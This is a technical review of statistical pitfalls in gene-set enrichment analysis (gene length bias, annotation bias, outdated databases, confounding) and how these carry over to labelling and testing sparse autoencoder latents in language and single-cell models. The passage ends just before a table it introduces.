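The hypergeometric test assumes that every gene in the background has the same chance of appearing on the list. RNA sequencing breaks this assumption because longer genes produce more fragments. *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* (Young, Wakefield and colleagues, 2010) introduced GOseq, a program to correct for this.

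A short gene might have 100 reads in one condition and 120 in the other, and a gene nine times as long might have 900 and 1,080. Both counts increase by 20%. But if counting is the only source of noise, the increase is 1.3 standard errors for the short gene and 4.0 for the long one. A set of mostly long genes will therefore seem enriched in almost any experiment.

GOseq first estimates how a gene's chance of being called differentially expressed depends on its length. It then replaces the hypergeometric distribution with the Wallenius distribution, which describes drawing balls from an urn when some are more likely to come out than others. Suppose the 180 active genes in the earlier example are long and each is twice as likely as other genes to make the list. The expected overlap is then about 13 genes instead of 6.75. The hypergeometric test would give an overlap of 13 a p-value of 0.02,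 although that overlap is expected from gene length alone.

*Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements* notes that newer software for counting reads has reduced the problem. A related bias can affect fold changes when the genes in a particular sample appear more or less active depending on their length. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* examined seven datasets in which a test that treated genes as independent had found both a true gene set and a false one. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven but missed the true one in two.

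Gene sets also overlap, so a researcher who looks only at their names can count one finding several times. When Subramanian and colleagues compared cancer cells with and without a mutation in the gene p53, three signalling pathways called Ras, Ngf and Igf1 scored highly, although only Ras passed their threshold. The leading edges of these pathways contained 16, 11 and 13 genes, and four genes appeared in all three. Those four belong to a smaller pathway called MAPK, which probably explains all three results.

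A long list of significant sets also makes it easy to pick out the ones that fit a story. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* surveyed 40 studies that had used the standard enrichment test on the presumed targets of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. The test reliably produces many significant categories for such data. Several of the papers discussed a few appealing categories, and their readers probably didn't know that hundreds of others were equally enriched. Programs such as REVIGO shorten these lists by summarising similar categories.

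### Ranking tokens instead of genes

Interpretability researchers have borrowed GSEA to describe what latents do. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied it to an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Instead of genes, they ranked the tokens in the model's vocabulary by how strongly a latent promotes each one as the next token. If $d$ is the latent's direction and $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $t$ as its output, the ranking uses

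$$w_t = u_t \cdot d$$

This shortcut, the logit lens, ignores anything that later layers do with the latent.

Bloom and Lin used three families of token sets and tested the 5,000 latents whose scores were most skewed.

| Family | Token sets and their sizes |
|---|---|
| Spelling | Starts with a space (33,135), starts with a capital (16,777), all capitals (2,775), all digits (1,691), punctuation (529) |
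| Verbs | Past participles (2,007), "-ing" forms (1,873), base forms (413), past tense (216) |
| Names | The 300 most common American boys' names and the 300 most common girls' names |

The method found several plausible latents. The test suggested that one promotes words in capitals generally, not just the pairs of capital letters its top tokens pointed to, and the texts that activate it supported this. A latent for "-ing" forms had the highest score among the verb sets. It did not promote "Viking", "Ring" or "String", which the tagging software had wrongly put in the set. Another latent promoted girls' names, including some outside the top 300, such as "Nicole".

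Other results were misleading. One latent scored highly for boys' names but was not mainly about names. It also promoted titles such as "Mr", its most suppressed tokens were related to women, and it often responded to punctuation after "he" or "his". Another latent scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but most English verbs use the same form for both, as in "pledged", so the two scores should count as one result.

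Bloom and Lin calculated no p-values and set no threshold because they thought such rigour was premature. They labelled the top three latents for each set and inspected some of them. This is reasonable for exploration, and they recommend estimating the false discovery rate in larger studies. But some sets scored higher than others across many latents, and they could not explain why, though they doubted that set size was the reason.

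### Which genomic corrections apply

Shuffling tokens would be the easiest way to get p-values, but it would make almost everything significant. For a random set of 2,007 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and equal steps, a score above 0.03 is significant at the 0.05 threshold.

The choice of background can produce a score far above that. Suppose that a latent promotes every token that starts with a space and has nothing to do with verbs. If all 2,007 past participles start with a space, the 33,135 promoted tokens include all of them but only 65% of the other tokens, so the enrichment score is about 0.35. Using only tokens that start with a space as the background removes this false result, just as using only active genes did.

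The ranking comes directly from the model's weights, so there are no samples to shuffle. Instead, one can replace the latent's direction with many random directions and recalculate the score for each. This keeps the relationships between tokens. If the components of $d$ are independent random numbers with the same variance, the correlation between $w_s$ and $w_t$ is the cosine similarity of $u_s$ and $u_t$. Tokens with similar vectors therefore tend to move up or down the ranking together, like genes with related functions.

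Differences in correlation among tokens could explain why some sets score higher than others. By the formula above, chance variation in the mean of a set of 1,873 tokens is 9.7 times as large as for independent tokens if the average correlation is 0.05, and 4.4 times as large if it is 0.01. Tian (2005) showed that such differences in correlation bias comparisons between gene sets unless researchers normalise the scores. Verbs ending in "-ing" may have more similar vectors than base forms such as "take" and "consider", though nobody seems to have checked this for Bloom and Lin's sets.

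Random directions may still be too easy to beat, since an SAE learns directions that the model uses. A stricter null would compare a latent's score on a set with the scores of all other latents on the same set. Like Efron's empirical null, this works if most latents are unrelated to the set.

| Problem with token sets | Remedy from genomics |
|---|---|
| No p-values | Scores from random directions or other latents, then Benjamini–Hochberg |
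| Some sets score higher throughout | Normalised scores, or CAMERA's correction for correlation |
| Latents that respond to a leading space | A background of tokens that start with a space |
| Tokens with longer vectors reach the extremes more often | Weights for each token, as in GOseq |
| Past tense and participles | Separate tests of the tokens that tell them apart |

For the last problem, Bloom and Lin suggest comparing words such as "began" and "begun", or "saw" and "seen". Comparing leading edges might not be enough, because the two sets can share no tokens and still measure the same thing if the tagging software puts "pledged" in only one of them.

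Enrichment tests on output scores cannot distinguish detecting a name from predicting one, a difficulty with no obvious counterpart in genomics. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score them as outputs, so a latent that detects a name may also seem to promote it. The latent for girls' names responded most strongly to the second half of names that the model splits in two, such as "ole" in "Carole".

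### Sets of latents

Bloom and Lin also propose testing sets of latents instead of tokens. A researcher could rank latents by how much they differ between two chatbots, then test whether the latents related to flattery tend to be near the top.

Testing latents as a set could help with feature splitting. In the earlier example, a difference of 2.8 standard errors disappeared when a larger dictionary split one latent into eleven, each with a difference of only 0.8. If the eleven are independent, their average is 0.8 × √11 = 2.7 standard errors from zero, which recovers nearly all of the lost evidence. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the average is 1.9 standard errors from zero. Sets could also allow comparisons between studies that use different dictionaries, since both dictionaries might contain latents about flattery even if no individual latents match.

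The background should include only latents that could have been selected. Many latents in a large dictionary are never active on a given collection of texts, and counting them would exaggerate the enrichment of any set of common latents. Frequency also biases the test in the way gene length does, because a latent that is active in many texts can reach significance with a smaller relative change. Sets of common latents will therefore tend to look enriched.

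With thousands of texts, interpretability researchers can easily shuffle samples, so they don't face the shortage that led biologists to shuffle genes. But with that many samples, the self-contained null hypothesis is almost useless, because two different chatbots probably differ at least slightly on nearly every latent. The competitive question is the useful one here, and testing it requires a correction like CAMERA's.

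The main obstacle is that nobody has a catalogue of meaningful sets of latents. Researchers could group latents by their labels, but the labels may be wrong, and some kinds of latent have better labels than others. They could instead group latents that are active together, but they should form these groups using different texts from the ones they test on, to avoid double dipping.

### Ranking genes by attribution

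Some researchers have trained SAEs on models of gene activity rather than language and used gene sets to interpret the latents. These models turn the activity of thousands of genes in a cell into a short vector. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, trained an SAE on such a model of human bone marrow. For each latent, Schuster compared the 1% of cells where it was most active against up to 1,000 cells where it was inactive. Schuster then tested which Gene Ontology categories were enriched among the genes that differed.

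The background was suitable because it consisted of the 13,431 genes in the data. But the tests treated genes as independent, and Schuster recorded every category with a p-value below 0.01. Latents had an average of about 95 categories each. The analysis found 2,499 different categories in total, so it must have tested at least that many for each latent. Even with valid p-values, about 25 per latent would pass by chance. Some categories applied to more than 2,500 latents, about half of the total, so they do little to distinguish one latent from another.

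Ranking by fold change has a further weakness. A gene may be more active in the selected cells without having any influence on the latent, for instance because it is typical of the same cell type. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, therefore rank genes by attribution, which measures how much each gene contributes to the latent's activation. They start with a cell $x$ that strongly activates the latent and find the most similar cell that doesn't. Then they replace the activity of one gene $l$ in the first cell with its value from the second, which gives an altered cell $x^{(l)}$, and run the model again. If $z$ is the latent's activation, the gene's score is

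$$a_l = z(x) - z\bigl(x^{(l)}\bigr)$$

They average this over ten cells and three comparison cells for each, then give the resulting ranking to GSEA.

Changing genes in order of attribution reduced a latent's activation faster than changing them in order of fold change. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because the test makes the same kind of replacement that produced the attribution scores. It shows that the method finds genes that matter to the model, but provides little evidence about whether the resulting gene sets are more accurate.

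The significance thresholds are also hard to interpret. For each latent, the group took the category with the highest enrichment score and called it a "weak annotation" if its p-value was below 0.005 and a "strong" one if it was below 0.00005. With 1,000 independent categories and no real enrichment, at least one p-value would be below 0.005 more than 99% of the time, and below 0.00005 about 5% of the time. Latents matched categories better than individual neurons did, which is more informative because the group applied the same test to both.

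An immunologist who didn't know which were latents and which were neurons also found the latents easier to interpret. In one case, the expert's label was about the maturing of skin-like tissue, and the enrichment test returned "skin development". In another, the expert recognised activated immune cells, while the test returned a signalling pathway. Neither method gave a clear interpretation for nearly half of the latents. This may be partly because 5,113 of the 8,000 genes in one of the two models did not belong to any category the test could use.

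## Annotation bias in gene and feature labels

A gene that belongs to no category can't contribute to an enrichment result, however much its activity changes. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* surveyed the Gene Ontology and found that TGFB1, the gene for a growth factor, belongs to more than 1,000 categories, while C6orf62 belongs to two and 611 protein-coding genes belong to none. Each recorded link between a gene and a category is called an annotation. The most trusted annotations come from published experiments, so the Gene Ontology reflects what biologists have chosen to study as well as what genes do.

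### How attention compounds

*Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) describes a cycle that favors genes that already have annotations. A laboratory measures every gene and finds several hundred that differ between patients and healthy people. The researchers run an enrichment test to find categories that these genes share, which leaves out any gene without annotations. They pick genes from those categories for closer study. Their papers lead to more annotations for the same genes, which then turn up more often in other laboratories' enrichment results.

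Haynes and colleagues measured inequality between genes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all genes have the same number of annotations and close to 1 if a single gene has nearly all of them:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of annotations of gene $i$, and $n$ is the number of genes. The coefficient for human genes was 0.25 in 2001, the same as for four genes with 2, 3, 4 and 7 annotations. By 2017 it had risen to 0.47, the same as for four genes with 1, 2, 2 and 11 annotations.

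The rise is weaker evidence for the cycle than it looks, because the group counted only genes with at least one annotation, and the number of these grew from 9,664 to 17,314. Newly included genes with few annotations raise the coefficient even if nobody favours the older genes. For example, doubling the first four counts to 4, 6, 8 and 14 leaves the coefficient at 0.25, but adding two genes with one annotation each raises it to 0.43. If we also count the unannotated genes on the group's list of 20,698, the coefficient falls from about 0.65 to 0.56.

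There is better evidence that researchers keep studying the same genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that the inequality in publications per gene had stayed constant since 2000. The number of papers on a gene up to 2010 had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the number from 2011 to 2015. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the 2015 literature.

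The group also trained a model to predict how many papers a gene has from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological properties. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers, and 15 properties did almost as well as all 430. These included the gene's length, how much RNA it produces in various tissues and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Biologists had long suspected that such properties make a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on the corresponding genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87. A gene's importance also affects how much it is studied. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to have certain kinds of genetic evidence of importance, but they received 13 times as much attention.

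Research attention to a gene has little to do with measured changes in its activity. Haynes and colleagues pooled 619 expression studies covering 104 conditions and more than 41,000 patients. Among gene-disease pairs with at least ten publications, the number of publications had a rank correlation of −0.003 with the strength of the expression evidence. Only 19.5% of these pairs were significant at a false discovery rate of 5%. The number of publications correlated weakly (0.110) with the gene's number of annotations.

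These figures leave out pairs that hardly anyone has studied, so we can't tell from them how attention relates to evidence across all genes. A gene can also matter in a disease without a change in its activity, as BRCA1 does in breast cancer. Haynes and colleagues are more troubled by genes with strong evidence and no publications.

According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, such genes are frequent hits in genome-wide experiments, but researchers seem to abandon them when they summarise and write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers similarly neglected genes that genome-wide data had linked to the new disease. Besides habit, this neglect has a practical reason. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied genes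 tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to investigate in standard laboratory animals and cells.

### The same genes, a newer database

Annotations accumulate, so the result of an enrichment test depends on when someone runs it. In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) tested 104 lists of genes that differ in various diseases against yearly versions of the Gene Ontology from 2004 to 2015. The list for influenza had four significant categories with the 2004 version, none of them about immunity, and 112 with the 2015 version. The list for pancreatic cancer went from none to 81.

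Biologists have known since 1981 that the body produces interferon-gamma, a signalling protein, in response to influenza. The Gene Ontology had no category for the response to interferon-gamma until 2008, and the category held only 15 genes until 2011. Two of those 15 were among the 967 genes on the influenza list. In 2012 the category grew to 87 genes and became significant. Tomczak and colleagues think the extra annotations came from the surge of research after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

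They measured agreement between two versions by the Jaccard index, the number of categories significant with both versions divided by the number significant with at least one. When they kept the structure of the 2015 database and used annotations from 2010 or earlier, the median index was between 0.04 and 0.1. The index can be this low even if every old result remains significant. For example, if four categories were significant with the older version and all four reappeared among 112 with the newer one, the index would be about 0.04. Much of the change could therefore be new results added to the old ones rather than replacing them.

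Groß and colleagues concluded in 2012 that enrichment results were fairly stable. They compared versions at most four years apart and gave credit for closely related categories, which the Jaccard index doesn't do. Both findings can be right, since small yearly changes add up over a decade.

Many researchers use outdated annotations without knowing it. Wadi, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis*, found that many enrichment tools relied on them. Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, note that one widely used collection still offers a set of pathways unchanged since 2010. Gene names go out of date too. In the eight years after one popular chip came out, 14.4% of its gene names changed, and enrichment software would not recognise the old ones.

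### Finding muscle in muscle

The results of an enrichment test can also describe the tissue being studied. Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015) explain in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* that the genes in an experiment are never a fair sample of all genes. Every measurement technology covers some kinds of genes better than others, some genes never give a usable signal, and each tissue expresses its own set of genes.

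Researchers studying human muscle before and after bed rest ran about 40,000 tests without correcting for multiple testing, then found that the resulting gene list was enriched for genes involved in metabolism and protein production. They took this as a sign that the list was sound, because those processes do change in unused muscle. But muscle expresses these genes at high levels, so a list of muscle genes chosen almost at random could have given a similar result. An enrichment result that makes biological sense therefore doesn't show that the gene list is sound.

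The main remedy is again to use only detectable genes as the background. Timmons and colleagues found that this often leaves no significant categories. The correction is imperfect because no technology detects all genes equally well. In fat cells, for example, one type of chip found about twice as many active genes as a published sequencing study. A better background also doesn't supply missing annotations.

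Researchers can also restrict the analysis to better annotations. The Gene Ontology gives each annotation an evidence code, which records whether it came from an experiment, a curator's judgement or an automatic process. In 2015, 57% of human annotations were automatic. Excluding these raises the average quality but increases the share of human genes without any annotation from 20% to 35%, by Tomczak's figures. It also doesn't remove the inequality, since Haynes and colleagues found similar Gini coefficients for all types of evidence.

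Reporting the database version makes an analysis repeatable, as long as that version remains available. Bora and colleagues point out that more than 10,000 publications used version 6.8 of the tool DAVID, a version that went offline in 2022. GOTrack, a website from Pavlidis's group, preserves past versions of the Gene Ontology. An old version only lets others reproduce the original result, so Tomczak and colleagues recommend also publishing the gene list and retesting it from time to time.

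The most direct way to avoid annotation bias is to follow up the genes with the strongest data, whatever their annotations. Haynes's group did this with PTK7, a little-understood receptor that their pooled data had linked to lung cancer. A drug that targets PTK7 later shrank tumours in preclinical tests and completed a first clinical trial. But one success doesn't show how often this approach works, and genome-wide screens also have gaps. Stoeger and colleagues found that recent CRISPR screens had no results for about 13% of genes.

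### How a latent gets its label

Language models have no equivalent of the Gene Ontology, so researchers usually rely on automatic interpretation to label latents. An "explainer" model is typically given the passages on which a latent is most active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label. The label depends on which passages the explainer is given and which concepts it can name.

Labels can omit rare words that a latent responds to. Suppose that a latent responds equally strongly to two words, one of them 100 times as frequent as the other. The chance that 20 passages that activate the latent contain no example of the rarer word is $(100/101)^{20}$, or 82%. The label will then mention only the common word. This may be why the latent that responded to both "coffee" and "coffin" had a label about coffee.

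The passages that activate a latent most strongly can also be misleading. If a latent is weakly active on formal writing in general and strongly active on contracts, the top 20 passages may all be contracts. A label such as "contract law" would then describe only a small part of the latent's activity.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, reduced this problem when they labelled latents from ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. For each latent, they showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 40 proteins, chosen to cover every level of activation from zero to the maximum. Claude wrote a description of the latent, then used it to predict the latent's activation on other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.72.

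Familiar concepts had an advantage here too, because Claude could read a protein database's notes on each protein both when it wrote the description and when it made the predictions. Its predictions were less accurate for one latent that detects a spiral structure missing from the database's labels. Across 1,200 latents, however, the accuracy of Claude's description was almost unrelated to how well the latent matched a database label (correlation 0.11), so the notes did not obviously favour latents that matched a label.

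Explainers also tend to label every latent. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE for ESM C, a newer protein model, with descriptions of all 16,384 latents written by GPT-5 agents. *RumiFold* (2026), which presents a language model that folds proteins, compared an ESM C dictionary of the same size with a protein database and could label 21.3% of the latents. Descriptions without a database match may still be correct, since the database is incomplete. But someone browsing a fully labelled dictionary can't tell which labels have independent support.

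### Labels that fit the data at hand

Many published SAEs come with ready-made labels, but Carlson warns that these are usually poor when researchers apply them to data unlike the SAE's training data. For example, a latent might be labeled "recipes" because its strongest examples on the web are recipes, when it responds to quantities. In survey answers about inflation, it could be active on prices, and the label would be baffling.

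Carlson's solution is to write new labels for the latents that pass the statistical test. An explainer reads texts from the researcher's own dataset that strongly activate the latent and describes what they share. A classification task on held-out texts then measures how well the description identifies those that activate the latent.

This addresses the mismatch directly but is less reliable on small datasets. If a judge classifies 18 of 20 held-out texts correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. A rare latent may not be active in any of the 20 texts. The new label also applies only to that dataset, so two studies could give the same latent different names. Each would need to report its explainer and texts, just as biologists should report a database version.

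A good score also doesn't show that the latent differs between the groups. Most latents that are active in answers about inflation will have labels about the economy, whether or not the experiment affected them. A list of sensible economic labels is therefore no evidence that the search worked, just as the list of metabolism genes was no evidence in the muscle study.

### An atlas of 107,000 latents

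When researchers train SAEs on models of biological data, they can label the latents from gene databases, but the labels have the same gaps as those databases. The largest example is *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Kendiukhov trained an SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two models that each learned from the gene activity of at least 30 million cells, and obtained 82,525 active latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

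To label a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activate it most and tested their overlap with the gene sets in five databases, at a false discovery rate of 5%. At least one set matched 52.4% of latents in Geneformer and 31.0% in scGPT. This difference may not come from the models, because Kendiukhov trained the Geneformer SAEs on leukaemia cells and the scGPT SAEs on a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells.

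Chance alone can't explain so many matches, but some might be due to the tissue. Kendiukhov doesn't specify a background set. If that set included every known gene, latents trained on leukaemia cells could match categories such as cell division simply because those cells divide constantly.

The atlas also lacks an untrained model for comparison, but studies of protein models have included similar controls. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on the result. Hundreds of latents responded to single amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but none matched a more complex biological concept. In the real model, up to 2,548 latents per layer did. In *RumiFold*, 13.7% of latents in the main dictionary had a label, against 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. Database labels therefore seem to separate trained networks from random ones better than automatic scores do,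 since random language models did well on those scores. It is unknown whether this is also true of Geneformer.

Kendiukhov checked whether the labels describe what the latents do. Removing one of 50 well-annotated latents from Geneformer typically disturbed the predictions for the genes in its label 2.4 times as much as those for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 1.0, which means no specific effect, but that test used made-up activity levels because the original ones had not been saved. The Geneformer result may not hold for other latents, since the test included only well-annotated ones.

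A harder test used cells in which a laboratory had turned down one gene at a time. For 48 genes that control other genes, Kendiukhov checked whether the latents that changed matched each gene's known targets. They matched for only three. With new SAEs trained on a wider range of tissues, they matched for five, none of them among the original three, which suggests that the successes were mostly luck. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which. However, the list of known targets is far from complete, so missing targets probably account for some of the failures.

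### Noise, discovery or gap

Slightly more than half of the atlas's latents have no label. Kendiukhov looked for groups of unlabelled latents with similar top genes in four layers of Geneformer. Kendiukhov also sorted all latents in those layers into modules whose members tend to be active together, then checked whether the unlabelled latents shared a module with labelled ones.

| Layer | Unlabelled latents that form their own groups | Unlabelled latents in a module with labelled ones | All latents in any module |
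|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| 11 | 2.3% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 96.2% | 97.7% |

The high figures in the third column are weak evidence that unlabelled latents take part in known biology. Each of these layers has only 6 to 12 modules, and nearly every latent belongs to one, so an unlabelled latent would almost certainly share a module with labelled ones. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and claims only that most unlabelled latents are not random noise, but the module test cannot show even that.

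Earlier work had traced the effects of only 30 latents per layer, chosen for their good annotations. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) instead switched off each of 4,065 latents in layer 5 and measured its influence by counting how many later latents changed. Eight of the 20 most influential latents (40%) had no label, compared with 46% of all the latents in the study, so labels appear to be unrelated to influence. These figures don't support the claim in Kendiukhov's blog post, *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, that the most important latents are "disproportionately" unlabelled. There is still good reason not to select latents by label, because doing so would have missed eight of the top 20.

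A latent's influence shows that the model uses it, but not that it corresponds to anything in a cell. An unlabelled latent might be an accident of training, a real pattern missing from the databases, or a known pattern that the matching procedure did not detect.

Failures of matching are the easiest to check. Simon and Zou scored matches with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of a latent's activations that fall inside a labelled region, and recall $R$, the share of the labelled region that it covers:

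$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One latent was active on two positions in each of 45 related enzymes, always inside the right region. Because that region is hundreds of amino acids long, recall was 0.011 and the F1 score would have been 0.02. When the group counted a region as found if the latent was active anywhere in it, recall and F1 both rose to 1.

Labels can also be too specific. Three latents matched a family of barrel-shaped transport proteins, but only one, with a score of 0.998, was specific to that family. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, responded to barrel shapes in general. If a dictionary listed only the best match for each latent, all three would have the same name.

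Gaps in a database lower the scores of correct latents. Suppose a latent detects a pattern in exactly the 100 proteins that have it. If the database records the pattern in 60 of them, the precision is 0.6 and the F1 score is 0.75. If it records only 30, the F1 score is 0.46, below the 0.5 that Simon and Zou required. Latents for poorly studied biology are therefore the most likely to go unlabeled. Benchmarks can share this bias. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* found that almost no gene in its curated disease lists had fewer than 15 publications. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* judges latents from a DNA model by how well they match known annotations, so a latent gets no credit for detecting something new.

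A second database can reveal labels missing from the first. One of Simon and Zou's latents detects a short pattern called the Nudix box. It was highly active on a protein without that label, but another database, InterPro, listed the pattern there. Old versions of the Gene Ontology would allow a larger test. A researcher could label an atlas with the 2015 version, then count how many of the unlabelled latents match a category in the current version. They would compare that count with the matches for random sets of 20 equally well-studied genes, since a larger catalogue produces more matches for any list.

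Retraining the SAE with another seed helps identify latents that are accidents of training, but the test isn't conclusive, because Paulo and Belrose found that some interpretable latents did not reappear. A missing database entry isn't evidence of a discovery. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), an earlier study of the two cell models, derived pairs of related genes from its latents, and 98.7% of the pairs were "novel". The study's explanation is that the pairs reflect genes being active together, which databases of gene interactions rarely record.

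A discovery needs a prediction that a laboratory can check. Simon and Zou came close with a latent that marks where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar. Only one of the enzymes they examined had recorded binding sites, which they used to propose sites in the others. The proposed sites have not yet been tested experimentally. In the last layer of Geneformer, Kendiukhov found two unlabelled latents. Strengthening them moved the model's predictions for immature immune cells slightly towards those for mature ones, in every cell tested. The next step would be to change the activity of the corresponding genes in living cells and see whether the cells mature.

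## From differences in activity to effects of intervention

A gene may be more active in patients than in healthy people because it helps cause the disease. But the disease may instead have raised the gene's activity, or a confounder such as age or a medicine may affect both. The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is to change the gene and see what happens.

### Genes that respond and genes that matter

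Yeast is well suited to this because laboratories share a collection of strains that each lack one gene. According to *High throughput mutagenesis and screening for yeast engineering*, the collection covers the large majority of yeast genes. If a strain grows poorly in salty water, yeast needs the missing gene to grow well there. Giaever and colleagues used the collection in 2002 to find the genes that yeast needs in several conditions. In four of those conditions, fewer than 7% of the genes that became significantly more active were necessary for optimal growth.

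In *Correlation between transcript profiles and fitness of deletion mutants*, Tai, Snoek and colleagues (2007) chose 27 genes that seemed more likely to matter because they were consistently more active without oxygen, whichever nutrient was scarce. They deleted each gene and let the mutants compete in oxygen-free cultures. Only five of the deletions reduced fitness.

A list of genes that become more active during a process can also omit necessary ones. *Filamentation Involves Two Overlapping, but Distinct, Programs of Filamentation* examined *Candida albicans*, a fungus that can grow as long filaments. In all but one of the conditions tested, most of the genes whose loss disrupted the filaments did not become more active when filaments formed.

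Such mismatches have ordinary explanations. A cell may switch on a group of genes together even though only a few of them help. When one gene is missing, another may take over its function. A gene that is always active can also be essential even though its activity doesn't change.

Researchers can't delete genes in people, but they can use inherited variation as a natural experiment. Porcu, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially expressed genes reflect disease-induced rather than disease-causing changes in the transcriptome*, did this with a method called Mendelian randomisation. To estimate the effect of body mass index (BMI) on a gene's activity, they took variants known to raise BMI and checked whether the same variants also changed the gene's activity. If variant $j$ changes BMI by $\beta_j$ and the gene's activity by $\gamma_j$, the estimated effect is

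$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j\gamma_j}{\sum_j \beta_j^2}$$

For example, if one variant raises BMI by 0.02 standard deviations and the gene's activity by 0.004, and another raises them by 0.04 and 0.007, the estimate is 0.18. The method assumes that the variants influence the gene only through BMI. To estimate the effect of the gene's activity on BMI, the group used variants that change that activity.

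They compared these effects with the correlations between traits and gene activity in blood samples from three groups of 488 to 991 people. For genes that correlated with BMI, the effect of BMI on the gene accounted for 17% of the correlation, the effect of the gene on BMI for none of it, and confounding for the remaining 83%. For triglycerides, a type of blood fat, the effect of the trait on the gene accounted for 10% and confounding for 90%.

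The paper's title emphasises the changes that disease induces, but confounding was about five times as important for BMI. Porcu and colleagues suggest age and sex as partial explanations, although they had already adjusted for both. They calculated the confounded share as what remained after accounting for the two causal effects, so underestimating either effect would inflate it. The data came mainly from blood, whereas a gene that affects weight through appetite would act in the brain, so the results are stronger evidence about searches in blood than about searches in general.

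CRISPR made it practical to change genes on a large scale in human cells. Since 2016, biologists have combined it with single-cell sequencing in a method called Perturb-seq. They silence a different gene in each of many cells, mix the cells in one dish and sequence each cell's RNA, which also identifies the silenced gene. Comparing these cells with untreated ones from the same dish shows the effect of silencing each gene, without the differences in age, medicines or processing date that separate patients from healthy people. Because the cells grow in a dish, their response may differ from a patient's.

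### What activations can't reveal

Intervening on a language model takes only some arithmetic, but researchers usually choose which latents to intervene on by looking at activations. Guo and colleagues studied how well this works.

In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked the latents by how much their activations help predict the probability of the right answer. Ablating the top latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the second edit was a quarter of the size of the first. The group chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common it is.

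They also proved that activations and outputs alone generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose that a model's activation consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2$ is 0 on every prompt. Two possible models compute their outputs as

$$F(x) = x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad G(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$$

Their outputs are identical on every prompt, so any correlation, p-value or classifier will be identical too. But adding 1 to $x_2$ leaves the output of $F$ unchanged and raises the output of $G$ by 5. If the 5 were −5, the output of $G$ would fall instead. The data therefore determine neither the size nor the direction of the effect. Better statistics, such as an FDR correction or knockoffs, can't help, because they use the same data.

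In the experiments, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied, mainly because the group compared only prompts with the same answer and length, and had at most eleven of each kind. Activations from eleven prompts can vary along at most ten directions, and even the smallest model has 768. More varied prompts would leave fewer directions unexplored, but researchers would still have to guess how the model responds between and beyond the observed points.

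Researchers don't have to guess, because they have the network itself. They can calculate its gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each part of the activation changes. Guo and colleagues use this to define the *intervention attribution* of an edit:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = E\bigl[\Delta(H)^\top\,\nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

Here $H$ is the model's activation on a prompt, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit, and $F$ is the log-probability of the right answer. Multiplying the edit by the gradient predicts the change in $F$ on one prompt, and $E$ is the average over prompts. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every latent.

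### Three sources of error

Guo and colleagues compared the attribution with the prediction of a linear probe. The probe fits a straight line to the relationship between a latent's score and the output across prompts. Its prediction, $\rho$, is the slope of that line times the average change that the edit makes to the score. The difference between the two predictions has three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

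The Stein residual, $s$, arises because a line through several prompts can have a different slope from the model's response at each prompt. The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises because the latent varies with other things that affect the output, while the edit changes only the latent. The edit–gradient covariance, $e$, arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. This term is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt, but can be nonzero for ablation, which removes more where the latent is more active.

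The group gives a small example of each. The last column below adds the actual average effect of the edit.

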